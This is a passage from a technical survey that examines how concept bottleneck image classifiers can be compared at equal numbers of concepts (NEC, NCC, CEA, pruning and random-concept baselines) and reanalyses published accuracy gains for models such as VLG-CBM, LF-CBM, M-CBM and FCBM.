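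To find out why the goldfinch score is high, a reader only has to look at the goldfinch weights, but checking every concept score that could have affected the outcome means reading all the active concepts that any class uses. Knab and colleagues note that researchers have hardly compared the benefits of sparse scores and sparse weights. The terminology is also confusing. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses "ANEC-K" for accuracy with K active concepts, so its ANEC-5 is a different quantity from Srivastava and colleagues' ANEC-5.

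When there are few classes, however, NEC severely restricts the vocabulary. With three classes, NEC 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues introduced NCC for this reason and trained M-CBM under both limits. The table includes ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes.

| Dataset | Concepts in bank | In use at NEC 5 | In use at NCC 5 | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Accuracy at NCC 5 |
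| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 278 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ISIC2018 | 73 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

A concept is "in use" if it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. On ISIC2018, NEC 5 allows at most 35 non-zero weights for a bank of 73 concepts. The NCC 5 model uses 47 concepts, so it must have at least 47/7 ≈ 6.7 non-zero weights per class on average. It gains 3.4 points from the looser limit, compared with about one point on the other two datasets. Comparing one model at NCC 5 with another at NEC 5 would therefore favour the first, even though both budgets are "five concepts".

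With $\tau = 1$, NCC equals NEC as long as no score is exactly zero. In the bird example, NCC is 2.67 rather than 3 because "red eye" contributes nothing to warbler. With $\tau$ below 1, the omitted concepts can still affect the class score. Suppose the contributions to a class are +10, −9.9 and +0.5. The first two make up 97.5% of the absolute total, so NCC is 2, but they nearly cancel. The class score is 0.6, and 0.5 of that comes from the concept that NCC leaves out.

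NCC also depends on the zero point of each concept's scale. Adding 1,000 to every "yellow belly" score and adjusting the bias to compensate leaves all predictions unchanged, but "yellow belly" then dominates every class that uses it and NCC falls towards 1. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each concept's scores to mean zero and variance one. Comparing models at equal NCC requires the same standardisation for every model.

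### A single score for accuracy and size

Controlling NEC requires changes to training and more tuning, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object. They propose a score that anyone can compute afterwards, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA):

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}}{(\log_k m)^{\beta}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 l \rceil$$

Here ACC is the accuracy, $m$ the number of concepts and $l$ the number of classes. The base $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart. For 200 species, $k$ is eight, because seven answers allow only 128 combinations. The exponent $\beta$ sets the penalty for using more concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25.

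On CUB, the SAE-based DN-CBM has 8,192 concepts and an accuracy of 66.6% in their comparison. Since $\log_8 8192 \approx 4.33$ and $4.33^{0.25} \approx 1.44$, its accuracy is divided by 1.44, which gives a CEA of 46.2%. For a model with 512 concepts, the divisor would be 1.32. The larger model has sixteen times as many concepts but needs an accuracy only about 1.1 times as high to reach the same CEA, for instance 76.7% against 70%.

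The exchange rate $\beta$ is a choice, and a different value would change the ranking. In Zhao and colleagues' averages for nine models over eleven datasets, DN-CBM ranks second in accuracy but sixth in CEA, while Res-CBM, which builds its concept bank gradually and averages only 291 concepts, rises from eighth to third.

The formula has some other oddities. For DN-CBM, $m$ is the size of the whole dictionary, however few concepts each class uses. The choice of $k$ assumes yes-or-no concepts, but these models pass real numbers to the final layer. With two classes, $k$ is 1, and a logarithm to base 1 is undefined.

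CEA penalizes the larger model for its extra concepts but doesn't measure how that model would perform without them. It may therefore be useful for ranking finished models of different sizes, but it isn't an equal-capacity control.

### Shrinking the bank

The most direct way to match two models is to delete concepts from the larger one. If its final layer is dense, meaning every class has a weight for every concept, this also sets NEC, which then equals the bank size.

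Srivastava and colleagues applied this matching to LM4CV, Yan and colleagues' method of searching for a small concept bank that suits the task. At NEC 5 on CIFAR-100, LM4CV scored 14.64%, while a random concept layer scored 29.52%. LM4CV also scored lower than the random layer on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB. On CUB, it scored 3.63% against the random layer's 25.37%.

The comparison does not show that LM4CV's concepts are worse than random ones, because the two models had the same number of weights per class but vocabularies of very different sizes. LM4CV had five concepts in total, which all 100 classes had to share. The random layer had 1,024, and its sparse final layer could choose a different set of five for each class, from about nine trillion possible sets.

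Srivastava and colleagues give much the same explanation. A dense final layer connects every class to every concept, including irrelevant ones, so the model can reach a low NEC only by dropping most of its concept bank. That is a fair criticism of LM4CV as a way to produce short explanations, but it doesn't show how good its concepts are. Testing that would require either a random layer that also has just five concepts, or an LM4CV with a large bank and a sparse final layer. Srivastava and colleagues did train a sparse final layer on the scores from LaBo, another CBM that takes its concepts from a language model, because LaBo had no procedure for controlling NEC. It reached 44.82% on CIFAR-100.

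LM4CV's disadvantage shrinks as the number of concepts grows but doesn't disappear. Over the five budgets from 10 to 30 concepts, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 averages about 41%, compared with 51% for the random layer.

Tuning may also have contributed to the gap. Yan and colleagues reported 60.27% on CUB with 32 concepts, whereas Srivastava and colleagues' version of LM4CV averages 15.25% over budgets from 5 to 30 concepts. The smaller budgets lower that average, and the two groups used different CLIP backbones, but I would be surprised if those two differences explained the whole gap.

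The choice of which concepts to delete also matters. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, random selection lowered performance by about 20 points at 32 concepts, so deleting a baseline's concepts at random can make its method look far worse than it is.

### Following a regularisation path

A model with a sparse final layer can keep its whole bank and reduce the number of weights instead. Srivastava and colleagues do this for VLG-CBM and LF-CBM. They freeze the concept scores and train the final layer to minimise

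$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_1\right]$$

Only the $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$ term, the sum of the absolute weights, sets weights to exactly zero. The larger $\lambda$ is, the fewer weights remain nonzero.

Training starts at a value $\lambda_{\max}$ that gives a very sparse layer. It then continues through 50 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to $\lambda_{\max}/500$. Each step lowers $\lambda$ by about 12% and produces another weight matrix, usually with more non-zero weights than the last. This series is the regularisation path. Srivastava and colleagues take the matrix whose NEC is closest to the target and set its smallest weights to zero until the NEC is exact. (Pruning can only remove weights, so the chosen matrix has to have at least as many as the target.)

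This is much fairer than shrinking the bank, since each class can use a different set of concepts. It still has a bias, because the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain non-zero. Suppose three uncorrelated, standardised concepts should have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. With a squared-error loss and only the $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$ penalty, the penalty subtracts the same amount, proportional to $\lambda$, from each weight. Subtracting 0.4, the least that leaves only two non-zero weights, reduces those two to 0.6 and 0.2. The first concept's weight is then three times the second's, when it should be about 1.7 times.

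The bias is likely to hurt a model most when its useful information is spread over many concepts of similar importance. Retraining the remaining weights without the $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$ penalty removes the bias. In the example, this would restore the values 1.0 and 0.6.

Using the same $\lambda$ for two models does not ensure that their NECs match. The penalty affects concepts differently when they overlap or predict the class poorly, so one value of $\lambda$ can leave ten weights per class in one model and thirty in another.

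The NEC chosen for the comparison also matters. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds all the models it compares at an NEC of about 30. This control is legitimate but generous, because 30 weights per class make even a random layer much more accurate. The results also reveal little about how the models would compare with explanations of five concepts.

### Cutting a model after training

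A shortcut is to keep only the five largest weights for each class instead of retraining the model. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on models trained on CUB by counting how many predictions changed.

| Model | Limit during training | Predictions changed by the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VLG-CBM | NEC 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | no NEC limit | 49.21% |
| LaBo | no NEC limit | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | no NEC limit | 98.34% |

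For the three models without a limit, a list of the top five concepts clearly doesn't explain the model's decisions, because the remaining concepts jointly determine the outcome in a large share of cases. Showing users only the top five contributions therefore leaves out much of what determined the prediction.

A figure as small as VLG-CBM's 0.12%, about seven of the roughly 5,800 test photographs, was close to guaranteed. The model already averaged five weights per class before the cut, so only classes with more than five could lose any. The comparison supports training at the budget, but it doesn't test whether VLG-CBM has better concepts.

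The experiment also doesn't measure how well LF-CBM can do with five concepts per class, because the remaining weights were trained with all the other concepts present. If the model splits weight between "yellow belly" and "yellow breast", each gets a moderate weight, and the cut may delete both while keeping a less useful concept that has no near-duplicate. A final layer trained at NEC 5 could keep one of the two and give it a larger weight. Using the cut model as the baseline would make the effect of not retraining look like a weakness of LF-CBM's concepts.

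### Keeping only the highest scores

Matching the number of active concepts requires limiting them for each image, usually by keeping the K highest concept scores and setting the rest to zero. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* builds a sparse baseline from LF-CBM this way.

In the bird example, the three highest scores belong to "yellow belly", "black crown" and "webbed feet". No class uses "webbed feet", so a third of the budget is wasted. "Long beak" is dropped because its score is negative, although the absence of a long beak was the third-largest contribution to goldfinch.

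Models differ in how much they rely on this kind of negative evidence. Srivastava and colleagues examined the five largest contributions to each prediction on CUB. For LF-CBM, 23% of them came from concepts with a negative score, compared with 0.56% for VLG-CBM. Keeping only the highest-scoring concepts would remove a good deal of the evidence LF-CBM uses, but almost none of the evidence VLG-CBM uses. Ranking concepts by the absolute size of their scores, or better, by their contributions, avoids most of this problem.

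The zeros are also a problem if the scores are standardised, because a zero then means "about average for this dataset" rather than "absent". The final layer may not have been trained on any input in which nearly every concept is exactly average, so it needs retraining on the scores with the zeros in place.

Schrodi and colleagues show how much a model can adapt when the restriction is part of training. UCBM passes each concept score $c_j$ through a gate,

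$$\pi_j = \max(0,\; c_j - o_j)$$

where the offset $o_j$ is learned. A concept reaches the final layer only if its score exceeds its offset, and a penalty on the gate's output keeps most concepts at zero. The final layer trains together with the gate. On ImageNet, the version without the gate used practically all 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.60%. The full model used 21 and reached 79.03%. On Places365, going from 1,825 active concepts to about 51 cost one point, and on CUB, going from 200 to about 81 cost almost nothing. (The full model also has dropout, which switches off random concepts during training, so the gate isn't the only difference.)

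A baseline with dense scores may lose little performance when most of its active concepts are dropped, if it can learn which ones to drop. Adding a learned gate to the baseline would be a much better control than applying a top-K cut.

### Comparing whole curves

Some differences in the number of concepts are hard to remove. In Schrodi and colleagues' main comparison, UCBM has 3,000 concepts on ImageNet and LF-CBM has 4,521. On CUB, UCBM has 200, LF-CBM 212 and the post-hoc CBM 112. They write that these differences make a direct comparison "hardly possible", so they trained UCBM with half, one, three and five times as many concepts as classes and plotted accuracy against the number of concepts. Accuracy rose as concepts were added, and UCBM did better than the baselines at comparable sizes.

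Stammer and colleagues plot the gap between each model and an unrestricted network against the number of concepts, on six datasets. They also plot how consistent the concepts are for the same numbers of concepts. This second plot is useful because a model could stay accurate with few concepts by giving each one several meanings.

A curve gives a fair comparison only if each of its points does. If the new model has a point for every budget and the old one appears only at its published size, the reader can't see how the old model would do with more or fewer concepts. And if someone made the old model's smaller versions by deleting concepts at random or cutting weights without retraining, the curve puts the old model at the same disadvantage at every budget.

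ANEC-avg averages accuracy over six concept budgets. It weights them equally and includes none above 30, so it favours models that reach high accuracy with few concepts. This is a judgement about what matters, though it may be the right one for explanations that people have to read.

### Random concepts of the same number

A random concept layer is a fair baseline only if it has as many concepts as the layer it is compared with, because even a final layer limited to five weights per class benefits from a larger pool of concepts.

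Srivastava and colleagues instead use one random layer per dataset for all the models. It has 1,024 concepts for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 512 for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet when the backbone is CLIP. LF-CBM's published banks are much smaller on two of these datasets, with 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 211 for CUB. By a rough calculation, the best five of 512 random directions capture about a fifth more of a target's squared length than the best five of 211. This makes the random layer somewhat harder to beat than it should be, so beating it is a strict test, but a model that narrowly loses may just have had a smaller bank.

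De Santis and colleagues kept the number of concepts the same but replaced every concept name in a CUB model with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". They then ran the model's usual labelling and training. The prefix makes the labelling model more likely to find the "concept" in at least some images. For M-CBM, they also withheld the example images that normally accompany a name, because these would have revealed the original concept.

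Untrained random weights show what the backbone and final layer can achieve by themselves. Sending random names through the full pipeline also measures any class information added by the labelling process, which can be a lot. The original VLG-CBM, for example, looks for each concept only in images of the classes that concept was assigned to. With random names, it performed nearly as well as the unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5, because learning to detect "bird pizza" was nearly the same as learning to recognise one species. A control with untrained random weights would not have shown this problem because it doesn't use the concept labels.

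### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following steps avoid the main handicaps when testing whether a new CBM still beats an older one if both have the same number of weights per class.

1. Give both models the same backbone and the same division into training, validation and test data. Standardise every concept's scores using the training images.

2. Check that NEC is the count that matters. If the claim is that explanations of a class are short, it is. If the claim is that a person has fewer concepts to check overall, match the bank size instead, and if it is that each image activates few concepts, match those.

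3. Choose the budgets before seeing any results, for instance 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and add one run without a limit.

4. Retrain the final layer of both models at every budget. Follow the regularisation path, take the closest matrix with at least the target number of weights, prune it to the exact number and refit the remaining weights without the $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$ penalty. If the new model's concept layer was also trained for a particular budget, retrain the older model's concept layer for that budget too.

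5. If the older model has a dense final layer, run it both with a smaller bank and with its full bank under a sparse layer. Keep whichever does better on the validation data.

6. Tune both models equally, with the same number of trials at each budget and only on the validation data. Zhao and colleagues' model, for example, has one setting with four possible values and another with nine, or 36 combinations per dataset. If none of them made any real difference and results varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 36 test results would still look about a point better than a single run. Choosing on validation data prevents most of that illusion, but a baseline left at its published settings would still miss any real benefit of tuning.

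7. For each model, train a random concept layer with the same bank size, using the same path and refitting. Repeat it with several random draws. If the model learns from automatically generated labels, also run its full pipeline with random names.

8. Plot both accuracy curves with their variation between runs, and report the bank size, the concepts in use and the active concepts per image at each budget. The repeated runs should include every step that involves chance. De Santis and colleagues report a variation of only 0.13 points for M-CBM on CUB at NCC 5, but all three of their runs used the same concept labels, so that figure leaves out any variation from the labelling.

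## Which accuracy gains survive when image classifiers use equally many concepts?

Most of the published accuracy gains are large when each class may use five concepts and much smaller when it may use thirty. A few disappear or become losses. None of the comparisons below follows every step of the protocol above, but most keep the number of weights per class roughly constant, and several test more than one budget.

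### The same concepts with more weights

Oikarinen and colleagues isolated the effect of capacity by training LF-CBM's final layer with and without a sparsity penalty. The sparse version has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, while the dense version lets every class use the whole concept bank.

| Dataset | Concepts in bank | Sparse | Dense | Difference | No concept layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
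| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.40% | 87.50% | +1.10 | 88.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.13% | 67.93% | +2.80 | 70.10% |
| CUB | 211 | 74.31% | 74.25% | −0.06 | 76.70% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 43.68% | 48.25% | +4.57 | 48.56% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.95% | 74.09% | +2.14 | 76.13% |

Both versions learn concepts the same way, so the differences come from the final layer. On Places365, the extra weights close nearly all of the gap to a classifier with no concept layer. If a comparison doesn't control for the number of weights, a new model could beat the sparse LF-CBM on that dataset by four points without having better concepts.

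CUB is the exception. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because the dense layer has 42,200 weights and CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs.

Enlarging the bank without allowing more weights per class had much less effect. When Oikarinen and colleagues stopped filtering out long concept names, the ImageNet bank grew from 4,380 to 5,347 concepts, but accuracy stayed at 71.9%. When they turned off every filter, the CIFAR-10 bank grew from 142 to 177 concepts and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Most of the added concepts had long names, were redundant or were hard to detect, so adding useful ones could still improve accuracy.

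"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" also compares LF-CBM with a sparse classifier trained directly on the backbone's features, again with 25 to 35 weights per class. LF-CBM beat this classifier by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 on Places365, but lost to it by 1.7 points on CUB and 2.4 on ImageNet. This is likely because the backbones used for CUB and ImageNet had already learned to recognise the classes in the test, so a few of their features probably suit each class well. A general-purpose backbone has no such features, so the concept layer supplies more useful ones.

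Results in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* support this explanation. That comparison used two general-purpose backbones on all five datasets, at about 30 weights per class, and LF-CBM beat the sparse classifier in all ten cases. On CUB it won by 56.91% to 53.34% and on ImageNet by 66.03% to 57.03%, both with a ResNet-50. (The paper describes the sparse classifier as starting from the concept layer, but its accuracies nearly match Oikarinen and colleagues' classifier on CLIP features. The ResNet-50 therefore appears to be CLIP's.)

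### VLG-CBM's lead over LF-CBM

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues ran the first large comparison at fixed NEC, which tested VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM gets its candidate concepts the same way as LF-CBM, but learns to detect them from an object detector's labels instead of CLIP's similarity scores.

Srivastava and colleagues ran both methods on CLIP's ResNet-50 and on two networks without CLIP, a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the ImageNet-trained network for both ImageNet and Places365. Within each comparison, the backbone and the number of effective concepts (NEC) are equal, but the concept banks differ in size. The results are single figures with no measure of variation between runs.

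ANEC-avg includes the result at NEC 5, where VLG-CBM is strongest. To see what happens at larger budgets, that result can be taken out again:

$$\text{mean over NEC 10 to 30} = \frac{6 \times \text{ANEC-avg} - \text{ANEC-5}}{5}$$

On CIFAR-100, VLG-CBM's accuracy lead over LF-CBM is largest when both use few concepts. At NEC 5, where each class uses five concepts on average, VLG-CBM scores 65.73% and LF-CBM 56.52%, a lead of 9.2 points. Averaged over all six concept budgets (ANEC-avg), the scores are 66.48% and 62.24%, a lead of 4.2 points. These averages imply means of 66.63% and 63.38% over the five larger budgets, a lead of 3.2 points.

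| Dataset and backbone | LF-CBM at NEC 5 | VLG-CBM at NEC 5 | Lead at NEC 5 | Lead on ANEC-avg | Lead over NEC 10 to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 84.05% | 88.55% | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 56.52% | 65.73% | 9.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| CUB, CLIP | 31.35% | 60.38% | 29.0 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 52.88% | 59.74% | 6.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| CUB, trained on CUB | 53.51% | 75.79% | 22.3 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
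| Places365, trained on ImageNet | 37.65% | 41.92% | 4.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet, trained on ImageNet | 60.30% | 73.15% | 12.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

VLG-CBM leads in every row at NEC 5, and its lead always shrinks as NEC increases. In two rows LF-CBM is slightly ahead over the larger NEC values, although VLG-CBM still has the higher ANEC-avg. The reversal on Places365 is consistent with the 43.68% that Oikarinen and colleagues reported for LF-CBM at about 30 weights per class on the same kind of backbone, compared with VLG-CBM's average of 42.68% over NEC 10 to 30. These gaps are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that VLG-CBM has no lead on Places365 once each class gets ten or more concepts.

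LF-CBM is not always the strongest baseline. On CUB with CLIP, LaBo reaches 41.97% at NEC 5, which cuts VLG-CBM's lead from 29.0 points to 18.4. The abstract's largest figure, a lead of 51.09 points, is over LM4CV on CIFAR-100, where LM4CV had to share five concepts among 100 classes. (Its deficit on CUB is even larger, at 56.75 points.)

VLG-CBM's lead shrinks at larger concept budgets because LF-CBM improves while VLG-CBM barely changes. On the bird-trained ResNet-18, VLG-CBM scores 75.79% at NEC 5 and averages 75.83% over the larger budgets, whereas LF-CBM rises by almost 19 points. VLG-CBM's concepts may suit the species very well, but its training labels also depend on the class, so its concepts could be detecting the species rather than the attributes they name.

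### A suspicious figure for ImageNet

LF-CBM's ANEC-avg on ImageNet with CLIP is 62.24%, the same as on CIFAR-100. This match could mean that someone copied a number into the wrong column. The conference version and a later revision of the paper have the same figure, so comparing them doesn't show whether this happened.

The figure seems plausible because *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* reports that LF-CBM reaches 66.03% on ImageNet at an NEC of 26, apparently with the same backbone. If accuracy starts at 52.88% with five weights per class, rises quickly and flattens out near 66%, it could easily average about 62% over the six budgets. An average of 57%, for example, would be hard to reconcile with that result.

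The same figure, 66.03%, also supports the reversal in the table because it is well above VLG-CBM's mean of 63.29% over NEC 10 to 30. The models in the two papers were trained separately, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Still, VLG-CBM's half-point lead on ANEC-avg should be given little weight, whether or not the suspicious figure is correct.

### Random concepts beat LF-CBM on CUB

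Srivastava and colleagues argue that accuracy at a small NEC is a good measure of what a concept layer has learned, because random concepts do badly there. Their results on the bird-trained ResNet-18 are an exception. At NEC 5, the random concept layer scores 68.91% and LF-CBM scores 53.51%. The random layer is also more accurate over the larger NECs, at 74.35% compared with 72.23%.

A rough calculation shows how five meaningless concepts can be enough. Suppose each of 200 species has an average score on each of 512 random concepts, and these averages are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The classifier scores each species using the five concepts on which that species' average is most extreme, with weights of +1 or −1. For a typical species, the five averages have absolute values of about 3.2, 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6, so a photograph of that species gets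 a score of about 14 for the correct class.

The same photograph's score for any other class is the sum of five ordinary numbers, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$. The highest of 199 such scores is about $2.75\sqrt5 \approx 6$. The correct class's score is well above this, even though the concepts are meaningless.

Real photographs of one species also differ from each other. If their scores on each concept have a standard deviation of $s$ around the species average, the best wrong class scores roughly

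$$2.75\sqrt{5(1+s^2)}$$

With $s=2$ this is about 14, roughly the same as for the correct class, and the classifier is right only about half the time. So random concepts work at a small NEC when the backbone places photographs of the same species close together. Training the backbone on those species encourages this, and a random layer does far worse on CLIP's features.

The random layer's larger bank is a less likely explanation. It has 512 concepts here and LF-CBM has about 211, but choosing the best five from 211 instead of 512 lowers the correct class's score in the calculation only from 14 to 13.

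However, a random concept layer can still do poorly when the backbone was trained on the target classes. The ResNet-50 had learned ImageNet's classes, yet the random layer reaches only 41.49% there at NEC 5, compared with 60.30% for LF-CBM. Photographs within an ImageNet class may vary more relative to the differences between classes. The pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled and growing pineapples. The number of classes is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same calculation with 1,000 classes and 4,096 random concepts still gives the correct class a clear lead when $s$ is small.

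LF-CBM may do worse than random because its concept layer reproduces CLIP's scores, which are similar for many descriptions of birds. Five overlapping concepts would then separate the species less well than five unrelated random directions. LF-CBM reaches 74.31% accuracy with about 30 weights per class, so the information is present but spread across many concepts.

CUB is a limited test of new models on this backbone. At NEC 5, the random layer scores only 7.8 points below the full network's 76.70%, compared with gaps of 31 points on Places365 and almost 35 on ImageNet. Averaged over six budgets, the gap on CUB shrinks to 3.3 points. A small lead on CUB is therefore weak evidence about a model's concepts, and a high score reported without the random layer's result is even weaker evidence.

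### M-CBM

M-CBM uses a sparse autoencoder to extract its candidate concepts from the backbone. De Santis and colleagues compared it with other models at equal NCC, the number of concepts that make up 95% of the contributions to a class. The table shows its lead over the strongest baseline with the same backbone. On CUB and ISIC2018, that baseline is a version of VLG-CBM whose labels don't depend on the class. On ImageNet it is LF-CBM, because labelling the images for the modified VLG-CBM would have taken about 300 days on a GPU.

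| Dataset | Baseline at NCC 5 | M-CBM at NCC 5 | Lead at NCC 5 | Lead on average, NCC 5 to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 69.12% | 73.70% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| ISIC2018 | 64.55% | 72.75% | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.20% | 72.18% | 10.0 | 4.6 |

On average, the lead remains but is less than half as large. On ISIC2018, it also depends on the measure of accuracy. Most of the skin lesions belong to a few common classes, so De Santis and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives all seven classes equal weight. By that measure, the lead is 5.5 points at NCC 5 but only 0.7 on average. With about 1,500 test images, a 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

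M-CBM's lead on CUB and ImageNet doesn't come from having more concepts. M-CBM uses 278 concepts on CUB, compared with 535 for the modified VLG-CBM, and 2,648 on ImageNet, compared with 4,523 for LF-CBM. On ISIC2018, M-CBM and the modified VLG-CBM use similar numbers of concepts, 73 and 80 respectively.

The source of the concept labels is a more serious difference. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1, a commercial model, both to name its concepts and to label images. When De Santis and colleagues replaced it with the open model InternVL3.5, M-CBM's accuracy at NCC 5 fell to 71.40% on CUB, 67.33% on ISIC2018 and 56.76% on ImageNet. It still beats the baselines on CUB and ISIC2018, by 2.3 and 2.8 points, but on ImageNet it trails LF-CBM by 5.4 points at NCC 5 and by 0.3 points on average over the six budgets.

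So a good part of the original lead depends on a strong labeller. But even this test changes capacity. InternVL3.5 gave many concepts nearly identical names, and the method merged those concepts, which shrank the ImageNet bank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768.

### M-CBM against VLG-CBM and random concepts

De Santis and colleagues also report M-CBM's accuracy at fixed NEC, but not the baselines' accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues used the same types of backbone on CUB and ImageNet, so their results allow a rough comparison.

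| Model | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, ANEC-avg | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, ANEC-avg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random layer | 68.91% | 73.44% | 41.49% | 61.97% |
| LF-CBM | 53.51% | 69.11% | 60.30% | 67.92% |
| VLG-CBM (original) | 75.79% | 75.82% | 73.15% | 73.98% |
| M-CBM | 72.54% | 73.70% | 71.23% | 73.00% |

The original VLG-CBM beats M-CBM in every column. De Santis and colleagues excluded it because its class-dependent labels make it nearly as accurate with random concept names. That is a good reason to distrust its concepts, but the claim that M-CBM beats earlier models at equal sparsity holds only if the strongest competitor is left out.

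On ImageNet, M-CBM leads the random layer by almost 30 points at NEC 5 and by 11 on average, so its concepts clearly help. On CUB, the lead is 3.6 points at NEC 5 and only 0.3 on average, and the random layer is 0.4 points ahead over NEC 10 to 30. M-CBM may be at a slight disadvantage, because the random layer has 512 concepts to its 278 and De Santis and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images for validation.

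De Santis and colleagues found a similar result on CUB with their own control, the version of M-CBM with random concept names. The version with real concepts was more accurate at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards the two had similar accuracy. On this dataset, then, M-CBM's real concepts improve accuracy only when explanations are very short.

### Leads at thirty weights per class

Accuracy differences are mostly small in comparisons at larger budgets. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* compares its model, FCBM, with the post-hoc CBM, LF-CBM and the hierarchical CF-CBM at an NEC of about 30. FCBM uses an auxiliary network to compute the final-layer weights from the text of each concept, so users can replace the concept bank without retraining from scratch. A function called sparsemax then sets most of these weights to exactly zero. The table gives FCBM's lead, in percentage points,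 over the strongest of the other three models.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.57 | +0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.15 | +1.30 |
| CUB | −0.77 | +0.96 |
| Places365 | +0.25 | +0.88 |
| ImageNet | +0.31 | +0.92 |

With the ResNet-50, all three positive leads are smaller than the standard deviation of FCBM's results over three runs. The budgets were also only roughly equal. FCBM had 29.2 weights per class to LF-CBM's 24.8 on CIFAR-100, and 29.6 to 26.0 on ImageNet. The extra weights could plausibly explain a lead of 0.15 or 0.31 points.

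FCBM has a clearer advantage with the larger ViT-L/14. Its ImageNet lead of 0.92 points is small but real, at almost three times its standard deviation, and the budgets there are nearly equal (29.4 weights per class for FCBM and 29.5 for LF-CBM). The paper describes FCBM as comparable to the best earlier models and ahead of all the baselines on more than half of the benchmarks. FCBM has the highest accuracy in eight of the ten cases, but four of those leads are smaller than the standard deviation of its own runs.

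FCBM's accuracy rose slightly with 50 and 100 weights per class and with the whole concept bank. The clearest gain was on Places365, where LF-CBM also gained most from a dense final layer. The baselines weren't run at these budgets, so the results can't show whether FCBM's lead grows or shrinks. VLG-CBM is missing from the comparison altogether.

The method of enforcing the budget affected accuracy much more than the choice of model did. One variant replaced sparsemax with a hard cut that kept the 30 most effective concepts. This lowered the ViT-L/14's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.63% to 65.15%, but raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on Places365 from 49.13% to 49.85%. An unsuitable cut can therefore lower a baseline's accuracy by far more than the roughly one point separating these models.

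### Chosen against random concepts at larger budgets

Wang and Paschke compared chosen and random concepts at still larger budgets. On CIFAR-100, with about 184 weights per class, random concepts reached 68.50%, the post-hoc CBM 68.98% and LaBo 70.98%. The post-hoc CBM's lead of about half a point over random concepts is well within the variation between runs. LaBo had a larger lead on UCF101, which has 101 classes of human actions, reaching 84.62% against 79.15% for random concepts at almost the same NEC.

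Combining the CIFAR-100 figures with Srivastava and colleagues' gives a rough picture of how LaBo's lead over random concepts depends on the budget.

| Weights per class | Random concepts | LaBo | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 29.5% | 44.8% | 15.3 |
| 10 to 30 (mean) | 50.7% | 57.3% | 6.5 |
| About 184 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 2.5 |

The lead falls by more than half between the first two rows, which come from the same experiment. The last row comes from a different experiment with a stronger set of features, so part of the final drop may not be due to the budget.

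Wang and Paschke's own model, which arranges the classes in a tree, reaches 72.29% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at an NEC of 55. It beats LaBo by 1.3 points while using less than a third as many weights. With random concepts, the tree's accuracy drops to 62.00%. Wang and Paschke express this difference as a percentage of the random version's accuracy and call the result the semantic improvement. It is 16.6% for the tree and 3.6% for LaBo.

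The tree's concepts look several times as valuable as LaBo's mostly because the tree's random version scores so low. That version is 6.5 points below the ordinary CBM's random version, while the tree's real version beats LaBo by only 1.3. A final layer that makes poor use of random concepts can therefore increase a model's semantic improvement. Such a layer is useful for detecting meaningless concepts, but the larger improvement doesn't show that the real ones are better.

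### UCBM and the size of the bank

UCBM discovers its concepts by factorising the backbone's features, then uses a gate to switch off most of them for each image. In their first version, Schrodi and colleagues compared it with LF-CBM on the same backbones.

| Dataset | LF-CBM | Concepts in bank | UCBM | Concepts in bank | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78.09% | 4,521 | 79.03% | 3,000 | 0.94 |
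| CUB | 74.38% | 212 | 74.58% | 200 | 0.20 |
| Places365 | 50.67% | 2,008 | 50.86% | 1,825 | 0.19 |

UCBM has the smaller concept bank in every row, so a larger bank can't explain its leads. But only its ImageNet lead is clearly larger than chance variation. Schrodi and colleagues don't report how much LF-CBM's accuracy varies between runs, but in Oikarinen and colleagues' runs its standard deviation was 0.29 points on CUB and 0.10 on Places365. CUB is also the dataset where random concepts do so well with this backbone.

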